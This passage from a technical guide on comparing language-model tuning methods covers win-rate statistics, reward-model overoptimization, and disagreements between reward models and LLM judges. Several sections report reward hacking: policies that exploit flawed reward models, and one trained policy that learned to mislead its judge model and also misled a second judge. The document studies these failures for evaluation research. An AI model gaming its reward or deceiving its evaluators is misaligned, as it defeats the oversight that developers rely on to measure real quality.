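|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003 |
| Chatbot Arena | model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018 |
| MT-Bench | model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7 |
| MT-Bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7 |

The two Arena votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a loss to a much weaker opponent lowers a contender's score heavily, and here the two leaders were almost tied. Huang and colleagues also found cases where bootstrap intervals showed a single leader, but removing a small share of the votes meant it was no longer the sole leader.

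This is a worst-case test, and a fragile first place doesn't mean that the votes were wrong. In a direct comparison of two methods, the test adds little information beyond the margin of error. If A beats B by 260 to 240, removing 21 of A's wins reverses the order, but the ±4.4-point margin already shows that the lead is uncertain. The test is more useful when some pairs of methods are never compared directly, because a few upsets can then affect the whole fit.

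### The minimum to report

A paper that ranks tuning methods by win rate should give at least:

- the number of prompts, and the wins, losses and ties for every pair of methods
- an interval for each win rate, calculated by prompt, with a statement of which sources of variation it includes
- the number of training runs per method and the result of each run, even if there was only one
- the number of comparisons and the correction for it
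- the judge's exact version and instructions, and the result with a second judge
- the judge's agreement with people on answers from the compared methods, separately for the prompts where people preferred each method
- the individual verdicts, so that others can recalculate all of this

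## When reward rises and the judge's preference does not

Testing on more prompts reduces random error, but it can't correct a reward model that consistently overrates certain answers. Training against that model makes the problem worse because it reinforces overrated answers along with good ones, and the share of overrated answers tends to grow with stronger optimization. The training reward model is therefore least reliable for evaluating the methods that optimized it hardest.

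### How optimization finds overrated answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The SFT model gives a good answer 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent and an odd one 2 percent. Their true quality scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a score for a feature that doesn't help the user. If only the odd answer has this feature, with a score of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the worst answer first.

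The best policy under the KL-penalized objective then depends on β as follows:

| | Odd answer (%) | Mean reward | Mean true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 2 | 0.454 | 0.743 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | 9 | 0.525 | 0.818 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.05 | 23 | 0.559 | 0.780 | 0.81 |
| β = 0.02 | 86 | 0.626 | 0.471 | 3.05 |

As β falls, the mean reward keeps rising, but the true quality rises at first and then drops far below the SFT model's. At β = 0.1, the policy has mostly moved from the mediocre answer to the good one. At β = 0.02, it nearly always gives the odd answer.

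Checking the reward model on the SFT model's answers would not have revealed the problem. The odd answer is so rare there that, when two answers differ, the reward model picks the better one 92 percent of the time. When two answers from the β = 0.02 policy differ, the reward model is almost always wrong, because nearly every such pair consists of the good answer and the odd one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states the general rule that if a bad trait is overrepresented among high-reward answers, stronger optimization (a lower β, or a larger N in best-of-N) makes it more common. The change scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the trait occurs in the starting model. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, and a check early in training can easily miss it. The collapsed policies in the sweep by Spangher and colleagues, which earned high rewards for identical outputs,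 are an extreme case.

### The P3O round robin

The 2023 round-robin comparison by Wu and colleagues is an early case where the reward scores and the judge's preferences disagreed. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and the reward scores came from the same model that P3O, online DPO and PPO had all used in training.

| | DPO (online) | P3O | PPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
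| Mean training reward | −0.298 | −0.302 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
| KL divergence per answer | 12.01 | 9.83 | 7.02 | 0 |
| Tokens per answer | 88.8 | 80.5 | 109.0 | 112.7 |

DPO's win rate against P3O was 49.5 percent by reward but only 45.4 percent when GPT-4 was the judge. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's larger KL divergence may explain the difference. They conclude that reward win rates need adjusting for KL before they match GPT-4's, but they don't give a formula for the adjustment.

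The 4.1-point gap between the metrics may be only sampling error. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts in the round robin, but its reward curves for the same data used 280. With 280 prompts, the margin of error on DPO's 45.4 percent is ±5.8 points, so the two methods could have equal win rates with GPT-4 as the judge. If the reward model and GPT-4 picked different winners on 30 percent of prompts, the margin on the gap is ±6.4 points. At that rate of disagreement, the gap would be significant only with about 680 prompts or more. These margins also leave out variation between training runs.

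The other published results don't need an adjustment either. P3O's mean reward is 0.311 higher than PPO's, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means a 58 percent chance of being preferred, and GPT-4 preferred P3O 57.0 percent of the time. P3O's lead over the SFT model is 0.893, which means a 71 percent chance, and GPT-4 preferred P3O 69.3 percent of the time. These predictions are rough because the formula is applied to an average lead, and leads vary between prompts. Still, P3O's lead over PPO predicted GPT-4's preference well, even though P3O had moved much further from the SFT model than PPO had. Of the three comparisons, only DPO against P3O has a noticeable shortfall.

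The training procedure could also account for that shortfall. Wu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest reward for each method, which favors checkpoints whose answers the reward model overrates. They tried five learning rates for PPO and reused the best one for P3O and DPO, so DPO might have reached the same reward at a lower KL divergence with a better learning rate. DPO's answers were also 10 percent longer, which accounts for about half of its extra KL, since KL adds up over the tokens of an answer.

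The evaluators also used different criteria, since GPT-4 had to say which response was more helpful, while the reward model had learned from preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4's verdicts weren't always convincing. When a user asked how to make soap at home, GPT-4 rated P3O's answer the most helpful of the four, even though it suggested freezing the ingredients and using deodorants. DPO's answer was little better, as it said that soap can't be made at home.

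So the P3O result is compatible with overoptimization but is weak evidence for it. It also doesn't apply to standard DPO, because Wu and colleagues used the online version.

### Gold reward and the square root of KL

The clearest early evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold evaluator to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller reward models, using PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold reward as the policies moved away from the SFT model.

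They measured that movement by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Best-of-N shows why the square root is a natural choice. Its KL divergence from the original model is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Suppose a perfect reward model scores the answers, and the scores follow a normal distribution. The best of 10 answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. Each gain is about 1.3 times $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, so a plot of quality against $d$ would be nearly a straight line.

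With imperfect reward models, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The constants α and β differ between the formulas and depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-N's gold reward peaks at a KL of 4 and returns to its starting level at a KL of 16.

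Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could be optimized further against them before the gold reward fell. Policies with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than those with 1.2 billion, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

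Gao and colleagues also discuss what kind of error could cause the decline. Suppose the training reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high training reward then selects equally for noise and quality, so only half of the apparent gain is real. But a higher training reward still means a higher gold reward on average, so this kind of noise can shrink a method's lead but not reverse it.

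The gold reward falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. When a reward model and a judge rank two methods differently, and the difference is too large to be sampling error, an error of this kind is a more likely explanation than random noise in the scores.

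Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and more data helped after that.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one and tested it with newer models. Their gold evaluator was a 70B Nemotron reward model, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

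$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. The reasoning resembles the best-of-N example. A KL limit of $K$ allows a policy to pick roughly the best of $e^K$ answers, but the data can identify good answers only among those it covers. Once $K$ is larger than about $\log M$, moving further from the SFT model brings no more real improvement.

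The peak gold reward in their experiments followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model. A fit using $\log M$ was almost as good, at 0.990, so the exact shape is uncertain. Either way, the returns to data diminish quickly. Under the theory, doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL limit by only about 0.7. A limit that is safe with 300,000 comparisons may be too high with 600. Two methods with equal KL divergence therefore aren't equally at risk if their reward models were trained on different amounts of data.

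### Overoptimization without a reward model

Standard DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the answers of a model trained with it can still get worse as training continues. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this with DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set.

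The win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With the weakest penalties, the 6.9B models did best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO and SLiC, and the 1B models were the most prone to it. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results when GPT-4 win rates replaced the gold reward, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

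Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference data constrains the policy. Suppose the data for one prompt contains two pairs, one preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and the other preferring the reverse. If the SFT model gives both answers equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest when they stay equally likely. A policy can satisfy this by giving each answer 50 percent, or by giving both almost no probability and putting nearly all of it on a third answer that nobody has rated. Real data sets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so there are many unrated answers a policy could favor in this way.

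Neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted a checkpoint's win rate once model size was held constant, so neither could be used to detect the problem during training. A length penalty didn't solve the problem.

This matters when comparing standard DPO with PPO. PPO's training reward can overstate its quality, and DPO's final checkpoint may come well after its best one, so a comparison at the end of training might show little more than which method declined further. The experiments used small models by current standards, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across RLHF, DPO and best-of-N.

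### Judge models as the source of reward

In many newer training runs, a judge model supplies the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this is safer. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce these grades from about 164,000 examples. Some gave a grade immediately, and others reasoned first.

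The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the top grade of 9 from their training judge, while their gold grades rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the decline, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

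The judges' accuracy before training was a poor guide to what would happen. Agreement below is with the gold judge's grades on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect. "Distilled" means that the judge first learned from the gold judge's written reasoning:

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold grades late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | fell |
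| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | rose |

Gold grades fell for the policies produced by the judge with the highest agreement and rose for those produced by the 4B judge, which had the lowest agreement.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of the policies whose grades had risen, and found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of answering well. Its answers also misled GPT-4.1 on the ArenaHard benchmark, even though GPT-4.1 was not used in training and compared answers in pairs instead of grading them. Someone therefore still has to read a sample of the answers, because agreement between a training judge and a second judge is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, especially when both judges come from the same developer, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 do.

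### Separate ratings for the training judge and the gold judge

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tracked both evaluators during training on creative writing. They fine-tuned a 32B Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and used it as the gold judge. It predicted correctly on 79 percent of new pairs. They then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts, and used each of these judges to provide the preferences for online DPO.

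Every 10 steps, the researchers saved the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts. They fitted one set of Elo ratings to the training judge's verdicts on these answers and another to the gold judge's. The two scales are separate, so only differences within each scale are meaningful.

In one run, a 4B policy trained with a 4B judge that reasoned before choosing. Its ratings late in training were:

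| Evaluator | Step 320 | Step 460 | Implied win rate of the later model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 1808.3 | 1971.5 | 72 |
| Gold judge | 802.8 | 501.5 | 15 |

The model at step 460 should beat the model at step 320 nearly three times out of four according to the training judge's ratings, but lose 85 percent of the time according to the gold judge's. The ratings are noisy, and the gold rating changed by 76 points between steps 450 and 460 alone, but its total fall of 301 points is much larger.

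Across eight matched pairs of runs, the gold Elo ratings of policies trained with reasoning judges fell an average of 130 points from their peak to the final rating, compared with 60 points for policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict. The policies trained with verdict-only judges also reached a higher peak in seven of the eight pairs, although the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set. In a separate experiment, training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2 percent accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3 percent accurate.

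How a judge learns to reason may matter more than whether it reasons, which could explain why this result differs from that of Liu and colleagues. Their reasoning judges led to higher gold grades, but those judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs with GRPO on the final verdicts alone. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained without the gold judge's reasoning also failed.

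The gold judge could also be biased, because it gave verdicts without reasoning, as the best-performing judges did, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups, it preferred the verdict-only group 42 times, which is too close to half to settle the question. Each setting also had only one training run.

A high gold rating didn't rule out serious faults. In one of the verdict-only runs, 94 percent of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect this, because the repetition shows up only across prompts. A count of repeated openings is easy to compute and would be a useful addition to any win-rate table.

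### Comparing whole curves

Choosing one checkpoint per method mixes up the quality of the method with how long it trained. To separate the two, experimenters can save checkpoints throughout training, measure each one's KL divergence from the SFT model and its average reward on the same prompts, and plot reward against KL. They can then compare methods at equal KL.

Wu and colleagues drew such curves by testing every 500 training steps. On Reddit summaries, online DPO needed a KL divergence about 25 percent higher than P3O's to reach the same reward. A table of final rewards would have made the two methods look almost equal. The round robin would have been a better test of whether KL explained GPT-4's preference if it had compared P3O with a DPO checkpoint that also had a KL of about 10.

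The score on the vertical axis matters, though. Wu and colleagues plotted the training reward, and a better curve there doesn't guarantee better answers. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the training reward at a given KL divergence but brought no measurable improvement in gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, much like stopping training early. They caution that this could depend on the training settings. Plotting a held-out reward or a judge-scored win rate over the SFT model is safer.

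KL divergence also doesn't measure harm. Suppose the SFT model begins 1 percent of its answers with "Certainly!" and the tuned model begins all of them that way. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6, even though the change is harmless. Now suppose the tuned model gives a dangerous answer 1 percent of the time instead of 0.01 percent. That adds less than 0.04 to the KL divergence, although it makes the dangerous answer a hundred times as common.

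Moving further from the SFT model can improve the answers. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the DPO penalty from β = 0.1 to 0.002, the recorded KL divergence at the peak rose from 0.06 to 0.89, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1122. They smoothed the KL values before saving them, so these are approximate, but the gain in rating is large. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some large reinforcement learning runs for reasoning have dropped the KL penalty. Limiting KL restricts the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't correct the reward. Subtracting a fixed amount from a method's reward win rate for each unit of KL would therefore penalize useful changes along with harmful ones.

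Two methods can also reach the same KL with different amounts of optimization. Best-of-N stays close to the original model, and even the best of 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of only 5.9. PPO changes the policy step by step and uses far more KL for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. Curves are most trustworthy for comparing methods that work in similar ways, such as PPO and P3O, and less so for comparing PPO with best-of-N.

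Plotting the gold reward against the training reward avoids this problem. When Gao and colleagues did this, PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. Replacing the gold reward with a judge win rate shows the training reward at which the judge's preference stops rising. Standard DPO has no training reward, so its judge win rate has to be plotted against KL divergence or the number of training steps.

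## Working out what a disagreement means

When a reward model ranks method A above method B and a judge model doesn't, the first step is to compare their individual verdicts, because the two win rates alone aren't enough to find the reason. This comparison is possible because both evaluators judged the same answers to the same prompts.

### Cross-tabulating the verdicts

For each prompt, record which method each evaluator picked, then count the four combinations. An invented example with 400 prompts:

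| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model picks A** | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| **Reward model picks B** | 50 | 110 | 160 |
| **Total** | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Method A wins on 240 of 400 prompts (60 percent) according to the reward model and on 200 (50 percent) according to the LLM judge. The two evaluators agree on 260 prompts, or 65 percent. They would agree on about 50 percent if their verdicts were unrelated.

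The 260 prompts where they agree contribute equally to both win rates, so the whole ten-point gap comes from the other 140. If the evaluators had the same underlying win rate, each of these disputed prompts would be equally likely to fall in either cell. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

$$z = \frac{90-50}{\sqrt{90+50}} \approx 3.4$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in a thousand tries. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the same test to compare two ways of scoring a model on the same items. An exact binomial calculation is safer for borderline results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example with two models and 10,042 questions, where the p-value is 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one.

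The 95 percent margin of error on the ten-point gap is about ±5.7 points. Detecting smaller gaps takes many more prompts. The formula Kotawala uses gives about 1,100 prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap if the evaluators disagree on 35 percent of them. McNemar's test doesn't allow for ties, so if the judge can declare them, the standard error of the per-prompt differences is the better choice.

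If the result is significant, an unlucky draw of prompts probably doesn't explain the disagreement, but random mistakes by the judge still could, because they pull its win rate toward 50 percent. If the reward model were right on every prompt and the judge were wrong on a random 35 percent, the expected counts would be 156, 84, 56 and 104, close to those in the table.

Now suppose the judge is right on every prompt. The reward model then picks A on 45 percent of the prompts where B is better, but picks B on only 25 percent of those where A is better. So the same table fits either an error-prone judge or a reward model that overrates A, and deciding between these explanations takes more evidence.

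### Five explanations and how to test them

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A reward model's score can be broken down the same way. The two scores may also reflect different definitions of quality.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Reward leads are small on disputed prompts, and verdicts change when repeated | Repeated verdicts, more prompts, new training runs |
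| Overoptimization | The gap grows during training | Held-out reward model, checkpoints at equal KL |
| Judge bias | The judge's favorite wins disputed prompts with longer or more polished answers | Length-matched pairs, a judge from another family |
| Different criteria | Disputes cluster in certain kinds of prompts and persist when repeated | The same criteria for both evaluators, tasks with checkable answers |
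| A few extreme scores | Mean reward and reward win rate favor different methods | Median lead, reading the answers with the largest leads |

Blind human review helps with all five.

A disagreement may be noise, because a reward model nearly always scores one answer higher than another, even when the two are equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) points out that a model can be good at telling good answers from bad ones and still give different scores to equally good ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and judges matched human ratings much less closely when answers were similar in quality, and when annotators disagreed with each other.

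The size of the reward leads on the disputed prompts therefore helps show whether the disagreement is noise. A lead of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring response only a 55 percent chance of being preferred, so it isn't surprising when the judge prefers the other one. If many of the 90 prompts have leads above 2, noise is a poor explanation.

Reward models also vary from one training run to another. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten on the same data and found that their scores for the same answer had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. This probably overstates the problem for comparisons, because some of the variance may come from models shifting all their scores for a prompt by the same amount, which doesn't change which answer wins. Counting how often the models pick different winners would be a better measure.

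**Overoptimization.** If A's lead disappears under a held-out reward model, the training reward model may have overrated A. But reward models also disagree about ordinary answers. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) used one reward model to guide the choice of answers and another to evaluate them, and the gain looked smaller when the two models disagreed more. The rate at which the two reward models agree on pairs of answers from the SFT model provides a baseline. If they agree on 80 percent of those pairs but only 60 percent of the pairs from A and B, training has probably widened the disagreement. If they agree on 60 percent in both cases, they may simply rank answers differently.

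Comparing checkpoints at equal KL would show whether the judge prefers A when both methods have moved equally far from the reference model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) trains each method with several penalties to cover a range of KL values. The checkpoints should be matched on measured KL, because runs with identical settings can end with different KL values and rewards. In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), both varied widely across five runs with the usual KL estimator.

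**Judge bias.** One way to test for length bias is to keep only the prompts where the two answers differ in length by less than, say, 10 percent, and rebuild the cross-table. Suppose 200 prompts remain and the disputes among them split 35 to 35. At the original ratio they would have split 45 to 25, so length probably explains much of the gap. The bias could still be in the reward model rather than the judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four evaluators it studied, but not in a Skywork model. The remaining prompts may also be unusual, for example if most of them ask for short facts.

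A judge from another model family can expose a quirk of the original judge. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 77.9 percent of the pairs where both had a preference, but different judges often make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 items, each with 100 human labels. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes from $k$ judges gives

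$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

By the same formula, two judges are worth about 1.4 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have all been wrong at once. The items were often ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found a similar result (2.0 votes) on preference pairs from RewardBench.

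*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language model judges and specialized decision models. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, which affects rankings by inflating the scores of weaker models. A second judge is therefore most informative when it disagrees with the first.

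The reward model and the judge may disagree because they apply different criteria. Sorting the disputed prompts by type may show that most are, for example, requests for dangerous information, where one evaluator rewards refusal and the other rewards help. Giving the judge the criteria used to train the reward model should then close much of the gap. Tasks with checkable answers, like those Feuer and colleagues assembled, show which tuning method is more accurate, a difference the judge may have overlooked.

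**Extreme scores** matter only if the reward table reports averages, so they can't explain the 400-prompt example, which counts only wins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* constructs a case in which answers that agree with the user win almost every comparison but have a lower average reward, because a few score extremely badly.

**Human review.** People should compare the disputed answers without knowing which method produced them or how the evaluators judged them. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) ran a small review of this kind, in which ten students compared 20 pairs of outputs with the method names hidden and the left-right order randomized. On average, 87 percent of the students agreed with the judge. But the judge had scored the two outputs in each pair differently, and pairs on which two evaluators disagree would probably be harder.

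The review should also include some prompts where the evaluators agree. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take improper shortcuts, compared two judges with human labels on deliberately difficult cases. When the judges agreed, they matched the human label in only 18 of 23 cases.

Suppose people review 40 prompts from each cell of the example. They prefer A on 85 percent of those where both evaluators picked A, 55 percent where only the reward model did, 60 percent where only the judge did, and 20 percent where neither did. Weighting each figure by its cell's share of the 400 prompts gives

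$$0.375\times 85 + 0.225\times 55 + 0.125\times 60 + 0.275\times 20 \approx 57 \text{ percent}$$

The margin of error is about ±7 points, so this result is just enough to conclude that people prefer A, but not by how much. It also suggests that the judge missed a real advantage.

### How well evaluators of the same kind agree

It helps to know how much evaluators of the same kind differ before attributing a gap between a reward model and a judge to the difference in kind. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) used three judge models and three reward models to compare answers from untuned base models with corrected versions. The corrections came from ordinary instruction-tuned models and from "aligners", models trained to rewrite harmful or unhelpful answers.

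Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The reported overall alpha was 0.28 for the judges and 0.43 for the reward models, but averaging the separate results for each correction method and benchmark gives 0.28 for the judges and 0.23 for the reward models. The two overall figures therefore seem to come from different calculations, and the detailed results don't show that reward models agree more than judges do.

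Alpha is also hard to interpret when one side nearly always wins. On one benchmark, the judges' majority vote favored an aligner's corrections 100 percent of the time, yet alpha was −0.01. When almost every verdict is the same, judges would agree almost perfectly by chance alone, so a few differing verdicts can bring alpha down to zero. Azmat and colleagues conclude that judges agree more often when an answer contains harm, but this property of alpha could explain at least part of the pattern.

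The two panels ranked the methods differently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. These are the average win rates over the original answers, in percent:

| Source of the corrected answer | Judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Granite aligner | 99.5 | 94.9 |
| Llama instruct | 95.2 | 75.3 |
| Mistral instruct | 94.4 | 86.3 |
| W2S aligner | 89.0 | 79.4 |
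| Ethical aligner | 33.2 | 16.7 |

Llama ranks second with the judges and fourth with the reward models. The judges had to pick the answer free of harmful content, while the reward models scored quality more generally. An answer that avoids the question can be harmless but unhelpful, so the different criteria may explain the gap in rank. Asking the judges which answer is more helpful would test this explanation without retraining any models.

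### KLQ and PPO

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) reports a disagreement between two methods, KLQ and PPO, that looked equal by reward. KLQ, the paper's own method, learns to predict the long-term value of each possible next token and derives its policy from those predictions. Its updates are provably equivalent to those of a modified version of PPO, so the two methods are closely related.

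Brown and colleagues used KLQ and PPO to train 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. The two methods finished with similar rewards, and when the researchers varied the KL penalty, both earned similar rewards at similar KL divergences. Yet GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's answers at every penalty tested on both data sets. The researchers suggest that KLQ may generalize better because it handles the KL penalty in a more principled way.

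The judge compared responses to only 32 prompts per data set, each in both orders. The published intervals are wide even at the 80 percent level. For an evenly matched pair, the 80 percent margin would be ±8 points if the 64 verdicts were independent, but the 95 percent margin with 32 prompts can be as large as ±17 points.

KLQ's consistent lead is more persuasive than any single result, because each penalty setting required new training runs. But all the penalty settings within a data set used the same 32 prompts, so an unusual sample of prompts could favor KLQ each time. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that they lacked the resources for many repeat runs.

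Overoptimization is not an obvious explanation, since neither method had a clear advantage in reward at a given KL. For the dialogues, it is more plausible that the judge and the reward model used different criteria. The judge's instructions covered honesty, helpfulness, safety and clarity, while the reward model's name, "gpt2-large-helpful-reward_model", suggests that it was trained to score only helpfulness. The two sets of criteria were probably more similar for summaries, but a 1-billion-parameter reward model could have missed a real difference in quality.

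The evidence so far justifies testing KLQ further, but not preferring it to PPO. A useful next step would be to collect verdicts from two judges on both methods' answers to several hundred prompts, cross-tabulate those verdicts with the reward model's, and compare the answers' lengths.

### Following both scores through training

A cross-table compares two methods at one point in time. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, instead follows one policy from checkpoint to checkpoint, and classifies each change by whether the reward and a judge's score rise or fall. The experiments used GPT-2-scale policies, several versions of PPO, DPO, and prompts from Anthropic's dialogues. A Claude model was the main judge and GPT-4o mini the second, and both graded helpfulness from 1 to 10. For 64 prompts, the study compared each answer with the answer from the next saved checkpoint, which gave 1,920 changes:

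| Reward | Main judge's grade | Category | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | stable alignment | 100 |
| rises | falls | reward hacking | 127 |
| falls | falls | optimization collapse | 99 |
| falls | rises | proxy under-alignment | 122 |
| unchanged | unchanged | conservative stagnation | 748 |
| only one of them changes | | mixed | 724 |

A further category, "evaluator gaming", covers changes where the two judges' grades move in opposite directions. It can overlap with the others.

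One example of reward hacking involved a question about tax software. The earlier answer named H&R Block and TurboTax, and the later one invented "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' grades fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

Averages can hide such failures. In three of the 12 training settings, reward hacking appeared on individual prompts but never in the average scores. PPO without a KL penalty had the highest rate, with reward hacking in 37 of 256 changes (14.5 percent). Subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from the reward lowered the rate to between 10.9 and 11.3 percent, but the intervals for the improvement included zero.

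The counts don't show that optimization caused these cases. If the policy were exploiting the reward model, the reward should rise while the grade falls much more often than the reverse. The two outcomes were almost equally common overall, with 127 and 122 cases, and for PPO without a penalty the counts were 37 and 30. Random changes in the two scores would produce a similar balance. The tax answer is a real failure, but the category also includes cases where the reward rose very slightly and a noisy grade fell by one point.

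Abahana also trained a model to predict reward hacking from the scores before each change. Its AUC was 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The strongest predictor was a high previous grade from the main judge, and a low previous reward also raised the predicted risk. Noise would produce the same pattern, because an unusually high grade tends to fall next time and an unusually low reward tends to rise. The training and test sets also shared prompts and training runs, so the model might do worse on new prompts and runs.

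The study found no reward hacking with DPO, but it grouped DPO with the SFT reference models, and neither score moved in 82 percent of that group's changes. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether DPO is safer than PPO. "Evaluator gaming" is also a strong name for what may be small fluctuations. It appeared in 14 of 31 comparisons of average scores, but in only one after Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.1.

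The categories are still useful for organizing an investigation. With larger models, repeated grades and several training runs, it would be good evidence of overoptimization if rewards rose while grades fell more often than rewards fell while grades rose.

### When a corrected bias comes back in another form

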